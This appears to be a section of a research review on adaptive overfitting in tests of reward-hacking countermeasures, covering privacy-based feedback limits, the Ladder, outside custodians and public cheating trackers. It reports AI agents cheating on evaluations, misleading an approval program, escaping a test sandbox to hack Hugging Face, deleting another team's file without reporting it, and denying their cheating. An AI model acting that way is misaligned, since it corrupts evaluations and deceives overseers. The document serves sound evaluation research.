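After the runs, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the program that approved methods before training. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a winning method.

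The share of excluded attempts is a poor measure of how much the scores overstate the methods' quality. Most of the inflation in a search like this comes from honest attempts, since a small revision can amount to a resubmission and no monitor would call it cheating. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' best score is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

The monitor could also have missed some cheating because it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. The researchers observe that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The approval step before training and the hidden data gave some protection that did not depend on the agents' honesty.

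### How well heavy tuning generalised

The methods still worked elsewhere after heavy tuning. Nine of the ten searches tried more than 150 methods each, several times as many as the team in the running example, and the winners improved on the untrained models on hidden benchmarks and in nearly all the audits. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results agree with the studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle, and extend them to alignment training against tests of only a few hundred examples.

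The later stages of tuning may have achieved much less than the scores suggest. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different positions in the ranking:

| Method's position on the tuning benchmarks | Deception (lower is safer) | Prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
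| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Mid-ranked methods already showed almost all of the improvement found in the audits. On deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than a mid-ranked one, although it scored much higher on the tuning benchmarks. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how well such small models can behave or on what can be learned from the tuning benchmarks. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle it.

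The transfer tests also used only small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The paper also reports tuning models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but Petri scores guided that search, so those runs had no separate final test. Most of the hidden benchmarks are public, so the agents may have known them from their training data, even though nobody told them which ones the study would use. In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so any blind spot it has would affect both steps.

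A human team tuning a countermeasure would run fewer checks than these agents but could learn more from each one by reading transcripts. This study gives no evidence that a method tuned this way would still work on new exploit types.

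## Limiting what each check reveals

Separate suites use up exploit types quickly, and most teams have few to spare. A team can instead keep checking on one suite but restrict what the researcher learns from each check. Computer scientists have designed several procedures for this and proved bounds on the remaining error. These bounds are useful for test sets with tens of thousands of items but nearly worthless for a suite of 12 exploit types, although a small team can still use some of the ideas.

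### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a database while revealing very little about any one record. It applies to procedures that add random noise to their answers. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one item and any set Y of possible answers,

P(answer from S is in Y) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from S′ is in Y)

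With ε = 0.1, replacing one item multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 1.105. An exact average does not meet this standard. The agents in the weak-to-strong study could work out a label by changing one prediction and seeing how the exact score changed. Adding noise to the score would have made this much harder.

Dwork and colleagues use differential privacy to prevent overfitting. Suppose a team develops a variant using only private answers about its suite, and that ε covers the whole sequence of answers. The argument then runs as follows:

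1. Pick any task in the suite and imagine replacing it, before the project starts, with another task from the same population.
2. By the definition, every sequence of answers is almost as likely with the replacement as without it. The team is therefore almost as likely to end up with any given variant.
3. With the replacement in place, the team never received any information about the original task. On average, the finished variant hacks on that task at its true rate for new tasks.
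4. Without the replacement, the average rate on that task can differ from the true rate by a factor of at most e^ε.
5. The same is true of every task, and so of the average over the suite.

If ε is 0.1 and the true hacking rate is 30%, the expected rate on the suite is between 27.1% and 33.2%. This holds no matter how the team uses the answers, even if it tries to overfit, because processing a private answer further cannot make it less private.

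The protection weakens with each answer. If each of k answers is ε-private, the whole sequence is at worst kε-private, and a finer calculation gives roughly ε√k. The possible overfitting grows with this total, so the team would like a small ε. But hiding one item's effect on an average of n items takes noise of about 1/(nε), so a small ε makes every answer less accurate. The best compromise sets the two errors equal, which gives

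ε = 1/(k^(1/4)√n) and an error of about k^(1/4)/√n

The worst case for exact scores is √(k/n), so adding noise reduces the dependence on the number of checks, k, from a square root to a fourth root.

### Thresholdout

Many checks only confirm what the researcher already expected, and it is wasteful to spend privacy on those. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that reveals new information about the held-out set only when its score disagrees with the training score. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and adds a little noise to T before the first check. For each check, the algorithm does the following:

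1. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by no more than the noisy threshold, with fresh noise added for this check, return the training average. The budget stays the same.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus noise, subtract one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a variant hacks in 20% of training episodes and 22% of held-out ones, the researcher will usually see 20%. If the held-out rate is 35%, the researcher will see a figure near 35% and lose one unit of budget. Checks where the two rates agree use no budget, so the number of checks can be exponential in n as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n². Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that the researcher does not need to understand differential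 privacy to use such a system.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the simulated analyst described earlier, whose classifier scored more than 63% on an ordinary held-out set even though the attributes it used were pure noise. With a threshold of 4 points and a noise level of 1 point, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

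In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal. A classifier that used exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the real signal. Both simulations used less noise than the proof requires, and a different kind, so they show that the method can work in practice but do not test the guarantee.

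The guarantee requires far more data than using a fresh held-out set for every check. Suppose a team wants 40 answers that are all within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement. Under the theorem's constants, the team would need about 1.2 million independent held-out items. With a fresh set for every check, it would need about 370 items per check by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 15,000 in total.

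Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the same problem with these guarantees. Even after they improved the constants, the guarantees beat simple splitting only when both the data set and the number of rounds were large. They proposed a more practical method called Guess and Check. The researcher uses one part of the data to guess a score and a margin of error, and the algorithm checks the guess against the other part. The check reveals little if the guess is correct, and the algorithm widens the margins for later checks if it is wrong.

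In experiments, Guess and Check improved on the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude and beat data splitting at modest sample sizes. But it needs enough held-out data to confirm a guess. With only 12 independent items, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 39 percentage points for a single check, so the suite could not confirm a guess precise enough to be useful.

### Counting the possible histories

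A second kind of guarantee does not need noise. If a researcher receives b bits of feedback in total, there are at most 2^b possible histories of feedback. Each history leads to one next variant, once the researcher's other information and any random choices are fixed. In principle, someone could therefore list every variant the researcher might reach before the first check. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a list fixed in advance, and gives a 95% margin of

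√((ln H + ln 40)/(2n))

where H is the number of variants on the list.

Dwork and colleagues use this argument in an algorithm called SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no. The researcher can ask any yes-or-no question about the held-out set, such as whether the hacking rate is more than 5 points above the training rate. The algorithm limits both the total number of questions, m, and the number of "yes" answers, B. If "yes" means a result failed to hold up and such failures are rare, there are at most m^B histories instead of 2^m. For 40 questions and two failures, that is at most 1,600 instead of about a trillion.

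Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if the score beats the best so far by more than a set step, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a step of 5 points, a hacking rate that starts at 40% can improve at most eight times, however many variants the team submits. The history of reported scores therefore contains only the dates and values of those few improvements. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test cases, the error in the best reported score is at most about (ln k/n)^(1/3), ignoring constants and a smaller logarithmic term.

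One version of the Ladder sets its own step size, announcing a score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best on the same items. Under the majority-vote attack, the Ladder's error stayed about as small as if someone had picked the best of the random guesses, while ordinary scores became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so this result shows only that the Ladder did no harm.

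The table applies the counting argument to the running example of 40 checks on 600 episodes. The last column treats each exploit type as one item, which is the right calculation for claims about new types.

| What the team sees after each check | Bits per check | Margin in points, 600 independent episodes | Margin in points, 12 exploit types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 40 variants are fixed | 0 | 8 | 55 |
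| Pass or fail, with at most five passes | about 0.5 | 13 | 89 |
| Pass or fail | 1 | 16 | over 100 |
| Overall rate, rounded to 5 points | 4.4 | 32 | over 100 |
| Exact overall rate | 9.2 | 46 | over 100 |
| Separate rates for 12 types | 68 | over 100 | over 100 |

These margins cover the worst possible researcher, so the usual error will be much smaller, but they are still a fair way to compare forms of feedback. Reporting a single rate instead of separate rates removes most of the information, and reporting only pass or fail removes most of what is left.

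Even one bit of feedback per check can allow overfitting. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proved that a search which learns only whether each candidate beats the previous best can still inflate a score in proportion to √(k/n). The proof assumes that candidates can behave differently on different test items, as the language models in the paper's experiments did. The models wrote programs for graphics processors, and a revised program replaced the old one if it scored better on a fixed set of configurations. Of the 53 final programs that were faster on those configurations, 16 gave no worthwhile gain on a held-out configuration or failed there. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one. The models also saw detailed measurements for each configuration, so the experiment does not show how much overfitting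 one-bit feedback would cause alone.

### Why the guarantees fail for small suites

The error rates are easiest to compare without the constants. The figures below are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Procedure | Error rate | 100 checks, 10,000 items | 40 checks, 600 episodes | 40 checks, 12 exploit types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | √(k/n) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.83 |
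| Noisy answers | k^(1/4)/√n | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| The Ladder | (ln k/n)^(1/3) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variants fixed in advance | √(ln k/n) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

With 10,000 items, adding noise cuts the worst-case error from 10 points to 3, which could determine whether a benchmark is still usable. With 12 exploit types, the error is 73 points, too large for a useful guarantee about a hacking rate that can only be between 0% and 100%. These figures leave out constants that are mostly larger than one, so the real guarantees are even weaker.

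More sophisticated algorithms cannot solve this problem, because even variants fixed in advance have a worst-case error of 55 points. Blum and Hardt proved that, in the worst case, no leaderboard can do better than the rate in the last row. The suite contains too few exploit types, and adding noise to the results on the same 12 types or revealing less about them provides no information about a thirteenth.

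Restricting feedback also does not remove the winner's curse. Suppose the team learns only whether each variant beats the best so far, by any margin, and publishes the last one that did. That variant has the lowest measured rate of the 40. If the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, its measured rate will still be about 9 points too low. Limited feedback reduces the further bias from tailoring later variants to the suite but does not eliminate it, so the team still needs a final test on other exploit types.

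### Correlated episodes

Counting 600 episodes instead of 12 types would not let the team avoid these margins, because the standard guarantees assume independent items and episodes of the same type are related. *Adaptive Statistical Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy* (Zhao, 2017) extends the guarantees to correlated data and explains that hiding one record gives little protection if related records reveal the same information. In an exploit suite, hiding the result of one episode with editable test files does little if 49 similar episodes still count towards the score.

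Zhao's solution is a stricter form of privacy that accounts for the correlations and generally requires more noise. For exploit suites, protecting whole exploit types is a simple, safe approach. But with ε = 0.1, hiding one of 600 episodes requires noise that averages 1.7 points in size, while hiding one of 12 types requires noise that averages 83 points, which would make the answers useless.

### Finding a comparable training score

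Thresholdout was designed for training and held-out sets drawn from the same population, where a large difference between the scores signals overfitting. This assumption fails for countermeasures to reward hacking, because a model trained not to edit test files should do so less often than it exploits flaws it has never seen, even without overfitting. Its hacking rates on the training and held-out sets will therefore differ at nearly every check, and each difference will use up budget.

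A development suite offers a fairer comparison, especially if the team assigned exploit types to the suites at random. But small suites also differ by chance. Using the earlier figure of a 15-point spread between types, the average rates on four development types and eight held-out types would typically differ by about 9 points. A threshold below 9 points would often trigger by chance, and one well above it would miss most adaptive overfitting.

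Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison figure can be any prediction of the held-out score and does not have to come from a training set. A team could therefore predict each variant's held-out rate from its development rate and the usual difference between the two suites. Estimating that difference would require several earlier checks, which would also reveal information about the held-out suite.

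### Limits on any efficient algorithm

Even a very large test set cannot support unlimited adaptive questions. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that no efficient algorithm with a sample of n items can accurately answer slightly more than n³ such questions in the worst case. In their proof, an attacker knows the population but not which items are in the sample. The attacker asks roughly n² questions designed so that accurate answers identify one sampled item, then designs the next questions to exclude that item. After about n rounds, the attacker knows nearly the whole sample and can easily find a question whose answer on the sample is wrong for the population.

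*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n² questions. Differentially private algorithms can already answer nearly that many, so no efficient method can answer many more in the worst case. Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require data with many possible values, because any question is easy to answer when the sample is large enough to cover almost every possible item.

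The Ladder avoids the n² limit because it only has to give an accurate score for the best entry so far, not for every entry. A team that makes 40 checks is far from the conditions of these proofs. The results matter more for the organisers of a public benchmark, who may receive very large numbers of automated submissions and cannot assume every entrant is honest.

Using separate scores brings back some of the difficulty that the Ladder avoids. Allouah and Duchi proved that with enough scores, the required amount of data grows with √k, even if the researcher never sees the scores themselves and learns only which variant is best under a chosen weighting of them.

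They propose a Frontier Ladder, which releases a set of scores only if it improves the best result under some weighting by a minimum margin. They also tried a similar margin in their attack on language-model benchmarks. On one benchmark, with a margin of half a point, the attacker's final entry was a false winner in 66.8% of trials with separate scores and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins produced fewer false winners but could also hide real improvements. When testing a countermeasure, it is simpler to choose one weighting of the exploit types before the first check and report only the weighted score.

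### Use with language models

No published exploit suite or major language-model benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to return its results through Thresholdout or the Ladder. The closest example is a study by Bertran and colleagues of agents that do machine-learning research. In one experiment, the agents were told only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight data sets, which included language modelling and reward modelling, their held-out performance matched or slightly exceeded that of agents that saw exact scores.

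This suggests that restricted feedback doesn't have to slow research much, at least when the changes being tested have large effects. An agent choosing between two network architectures may need only one bit of feedback to see which is better, but a team choosing between two similar penalty weights could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

The experiment's guarantees were also useful, because the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. With 50 checks and at most seven improvements, the basic formula gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper formula for the five classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and held-out scores actually differed by at most 1.9 points. For the seventh improvement, the basic formula would give a margin of about 14 points with 600 independent episodes and 96 points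 with 12 exploit types.

Bertran and colleagues warn that counting bits works only if the feedback is the agent's sole source of information about the validation data. A model that memorised some of that data before the experiment has another source. So do researchers who wrote an exploit suite themselves, because they know its flaws in detail, however little each check reveals.

### What a small team can do

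A small team can allow unlimited access to a development suite and restrict feedback only on the validation suite. The most useful restriction is to return only pass or fail against a mark set in advance, and to stop at the first pass. Until then, every result is "fail" whichever variants the team submits, so the team can't use the results to tailor the next variant. The chance that a bad variant passes is therefore at most the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that a bad variant passes on a single attempt.

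Suppose the validation suite has 12 exploit types, the average rate has a standard error of 4.3 points as before, and the mark is a hacking rate of 20%. Using a normal approximation:

| True hacking rate on new types | Chance of passing one check | Upper limit for five checks | Upper limit for 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 42% |
| 12% | 97% | – | – |

The team can be fairly confident that a variant that passes hacks less than 30% of the time if it makes five attempts, but not if it makes 40, so it needs to set a limit on attempts before the first check. The pass mark also has to be strict. With a mark of 28%, a variant that hacks 30% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of passing on a single attempt. The final test is still needed to measure how much the countermeasure reduces hacking, because a pass doesn't show this.

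If the team needs a number, it can use the overall rate, rounded coarsely. Blum and Hardt showed that the majority-vote attack still works when scores have errors of up to 1/√n, which is about 4 percentage points for 600 episodes. Rounding to the nearest point would therefore offer little protection, while rounding to the nearest 10 points would remove much more information. The person who runs the checks should also avoid saying that a variant "only just missed", because that reveals information the rounding was meant to hide.

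Transcripts should stay with someone who does not develop the methods. One transcript can reveal what the flaw is and how the model found it, so adding noise to the score afterwards does not help. The same goes for descriptions of the suite. In Gallego's experiments, the instructions for three tasks accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and in four cases a model wrote special code for it and passed the held-out test. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the tasks, the special code disappeared in all four cases. The sample is small, but a developer who knows that the validation suite contains stalling programs could just as easily add stalling tasks to the training data without seeing any scores.

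## Having a third party hold the suite

If a team does not want its knowledge of the flaws to influence its method, it can ask another organisation to write the suite and keep the environments secret. The team sends this custodian a model, and the custodian tests it and sends back a result.

A third party can protect the test items, but the developer still learns from the results. If the third party returns a hacking rate for every submission, the developer can keep the variant with the lowest rate and build the next one from it. The winner's curse is just as large whoever holds the 12 exploit types. The agents in the weak-to-strong study inflated their scores without ever seeing the labels.

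| How a suite can influence a method | Does outside custody prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Test items enter the training data | Yes, if the developer never receives the prompts |
| The developer reads transcripts and writes similar training tasks | Yes, if the custodian keeps the transcripts |
| The developer picks the variant with the best score | No |
| Each variant builds on earlier scores | No, unless the custodian limits the checks or the detail it returns |
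| The developer publishes only its best result | Only if the custodian publishes the others |

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. Its questions can't leak in advance because users make them up on the spot. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores like chess Elo ratings. On this scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

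Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million contests between 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and left most of the scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

The site's operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so that companies can't simply report their highest test score. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores hidden.

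The two sides also disagree about how much private testing inflates scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation in which testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 100 points. In a longer reply, Arena, the organisation that runs the site, put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6% of contests.

The best-of-k formula explains the difference. For 50 equally good variants, c(k) is 2.25, so an inflation of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. For 20 variants, c(k) is 1.87, so a gain of 100 points requires scores with a standard deviation of about 54 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily and that the simulation mixes real differences in quality with noise. The objection is fair, because if variants truly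 differ by that much, the company has found a better model, which a benchmark is supposed to help it do.

Arena also argues that the inflation disappears as new users vote. The new votes are not inflated, but a score that pools them with the old votes loses its inflation slowly. If the first 3,000 votes put a model 11 points too high, another 2,000 would still leave it 6.6 points too high. Arena has promised that if a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena will mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 votes from after the release. A score based only on votes from after the release would not be inflated this way.

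Fresh votes don't remove every kind of overfitting, however. A variant may win because its tone or length suits the site's users, and new voters will probably like it for the same reason. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines evaluators that hide some or all of their methods, warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. A custodian of an exploit suite has a harder problem, because new episodes cost money and new exploit types take work to invent. Like more votes from the same users, more episodes of the same 12 types don't remove overfitting to those types.

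Singh and colleagues also trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions from the same source. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show that scores on the live site would rise as much. Arena is right about the live site, but the experiment still shows that a developer can gain a lot from old test questions when the new ones are of the same kind.

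Companies had very unequal access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on it, as the paper acknowledges.

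### The double-blind pilot

On Chatbot Arena, the companies receive the prompts because they run the models on their own servers. Any custodian who tests a model through its developer's servers also reveals the prompts to the developer. The developer could promise not to record them, which the custodian would have to take on trust, or it could trust the custodian with the model's weights.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried a technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small Gemini model inside secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read what is in their memory. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that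 works on audits of AI companies, tested it first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own unreleased prompts.

The enclaves ran on graphics processors in Google's cloud, and PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the work. A test of this kind generally goes as follows:

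1. The developer supplies the model's weights and the evaluator supplies the prompts and the test code, all in encrypted form.
2. Both sides approve the code that will run, so that neither can slip in a program that copies the other's files.
3. The enclave's hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded. Each side checks the record before its key unlocks its files.
4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave.
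5. The responses go to the evaluator and not to the developer.

| Party | What it brought | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model | The prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | MLCommons' prompts | The model's weights |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts | The model's weights |

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute rehearsed the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology data set. OpenMined says that trial helped to improve the software but had no real secrets to protect. The main achievement of the 2026 pilot is that it used the method with real secrets. Neither announcement gives the model's scores, the cost of the runs or the time they took, and both refer readers to a joint technical report for the findings.

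In the pilot, "double-blind" means only that each side kept its files secret from the other. The term may mislead readers who know it from medicine, where neither the patients in a drug trial nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, so their expectations don't affect the result. The pilot's evaluators knew which model they were testing, and Google knew that a test was taking place. Keeping the files secret also doesn't stop the model from recognising a test.

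The evaluators also had to trust Google in one respect, because Google provided both the model and the cloud. The signed record reduces this problem, but the evaluators still rely on the hardware and on the service that checks its signatures. OpenMined also lists Google among its early funders. A test in a cloud owned by neither party would be more convincing.

Exploit suites would be harder to run this way. The pilot used prompts and written responses, but an agent in an exploit environment edits files, runs programs and may try to reach the internet, so the whole environment and its grader would have to fit inside the enclave. A custodian also has to protect its suite from the models as well as from their developers, because agents may attack whatever holds the answers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that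 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

An enclave could help with adaptive reuse by giving the custodian a reliable count of the checks, since both sides must approve each run. But if the developer gets a score back after every run, it can tune against those scores just as it could with any other secret suite.

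### Outside tests of reward hacking

The largest public test of reward hacking by an outside organisation is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and its reward-hacking benchmark has results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

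| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The large differences in this table are real, at least for these scenarios, but the small ones mean little. An agent could score 0.8% by cheating one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. An interval for kinds of exploit outside the benchmark would be wider if the model's rate varies much between the 11 environments.

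Gray Swan also counts some behaviour that falls outside a narrow definition of reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This is careless or harmful, but doesn't necessarily exploit a flaw in the grading. A developer whose countermeasure targets grading flaws would need separate rates for such cases.

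The scenarios are private, which keeps them out of training data. Gray Swan publishes every result and lets anyone reuse the data, which Faisal says include rates for each model in each environment. It tests models when they come out, so a company normally gets one score for each release and can't try 40 variants on the public tracker. This protects against adaptive overfitting much better than Chatbot Arena's private testing did.

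However, the tracker can't show whether a countermeasure works. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in size, data and almost everything else about their training, so the gap between them could have many causes. To test a countermeasure, a custodian would need two versions of the same model, one trained with the countermeasure and one without.

Other outside tests have found cheating in current models. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Thaman tested 13 models from several companies. The hacking rates in these studies aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

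### Terms for a custodian

A custodian has to set its rules before the first submission, because a developer with a disappointing score will ask for exceptions. The most important rule is how many submissions each developer gets. Singh and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena let each provider test at most three variants at a time. In the running example, with 12 exploit types, choosing the best of three equally good variants would make a method look 3.7 points better than it is, compared with 8.7 points for the best of 27. But under a limit on simultaneous tests alone, a developer could still test three variants a month, or 36 a year, so a custodian should limit submissions over the whole life of the suite.

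A final test needs only two submissions, the treated model and the untreated one. If a run fails for technical reasons, the custodian can repeat it, as long as whoever makes that decision hasn't seen the score. The custodian should refuse to repeat a run just because the result was surprising.

The custodian should also decide in advance how much detail to return, and it should keep the transcripts to itself. It can enforce a pass mark or coarse rounding more easily than a team can enforce them on itself.

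Published results also give developers feedback. When Gray Swan publishes rates for each environment, outsiders can see whether one odd environment drives a model's score, but a developer can also see where its own model cheats and work on that before the next release. A custodian could publish the overall rate immediately and the rates for each environment only after retiring the exploit types involved, so that the detailed results don't guide work on the current suite.

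Singh and colleagues want every score on Chatbot Arena to be permanent and public, including those of private variants. Arena's policy is to publish scores only for models that the public can use. A custodian could mostly satisfy both by publishing the number of unreleased variants and the spread of their scores without naming them. Readers could then estimate how much choosing the best variant had inflated its score. The custodian should also record exactly which weights it tested because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the same as the one available to customers.

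Replacing part of the suite removes only part of the overfitting. Suppose the team in the running example has made its 40 checks and the custodian then swaps three of the 12 exploit types for new ones. The winner's rate is still about 9 points too low on the nine old types but right on average on the three new ones, so its overall score is about 7 points too low. The custodian could report the three new types separately, but with a 15-point spread between types, their average would have a standard error of 8.7 points. Replacing all the types before an important test is better. The ArenaHard experiment also suggests that new problems of the old types would not be enough, since developers can train on old items and do better on similar ones.

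This takes many exploit types, which gives a custodian an advantage over a single team because several developers can share the cost. With 48 types and the same spread, the standard error of the average falls from 4.3 points to 2.2, so a 95% confidence interval is a little over 4 points in each direction.

The custodian's financial ties to AI companies also matter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, says that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, and that evaluators should have no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Both documents concern evaluators who work inside AI companies with access to internal information,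 but their conditions suit custodians too.

They leave out a conflict of interest that matters for adaptive reuse. A custodian that profits from each check earns more by allowing more checks, and a 600-episode check costs $3,000 to $30,000 at Thaman's prices of $5 to $50 per episode. A flat annual fee, or government or foundation funding, would remove the incentive to allow more checks.

Gray Swan meets some of these conditions. According to InternetUA, it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control of the results. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers frontier companies findings they can cite when they release a model. Whether this breaks the Forum's rule depends on how much of Gray Swan's income comes from the companies it ranks. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks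 with Nvidia, whose models appear on the tracker. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators.

A custodian that sells private tests should keep its public suite out of them, because a paying customer could otherwise tune against the suite before the official test. The custodian should also disclose any developer's part in writing the suite. Gray Swan's changelog for December 2 mentions a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking benchmark. If that means Meta helped write scenarios, the results for Meta's models should carry a note saying so.

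### Whether outsiders can trust a secret suite

The main objection to outside custody is that only the custodian can check the quality of a secret suite. In EvilGenie, for example, nine ambiguous problems produced most of the clear hacks by commercial coding agents. Readers who know this can discount those problems. If a custodian had kept the suite secret and missed the ambiguity, a model could have scored badly for reasonable behaviour, and its developer could not have shown this.

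Roth and colleagues took the opposite approach and released all their environments and agent transcripts. Anyone can look for broken tasks or dispute what counts as a hack, but they can also train on the environments, deliberately or by accident. An open suite therefore loses its value as an independent test sooner than a secret one.

A custodian can answer much of the objection by publishing each group of environments when it stops using them. To prove that these are the ones it used, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the files before the first test. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and changing the files would change the code. The drawback is that errors would be discovered only after people had relied on the scores, and the custodian would then have to publish corrections to the old results.

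The custodian can find some errors earlier by publishing a random sample of the suite at the start. A random sample of 20 of the 154 EvilGenie problems would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of the nine ambiguous ones. The sample has to be random because a custodian would be tempted to show its best work. Published items can no longer serve as a secret test, which is a substantial loss when the suite has only 12 exploit types. Publishing three would leave nine and raise the standard error for new exploit types from 4.3 to 5 points.

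Outside reviewers can also inspect the whole suite under a confidentiality agreement. They should try the tasks, check that an honest solution passes, and judge a sample of transcripts without knowing which model produced them. This works only if the reviewers are independent of the custodian and free to publish criticism. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. Two custodians could also review each other's suites on the same terms. Each would then know the flaws in the other's suite, so neither should help developers train models.

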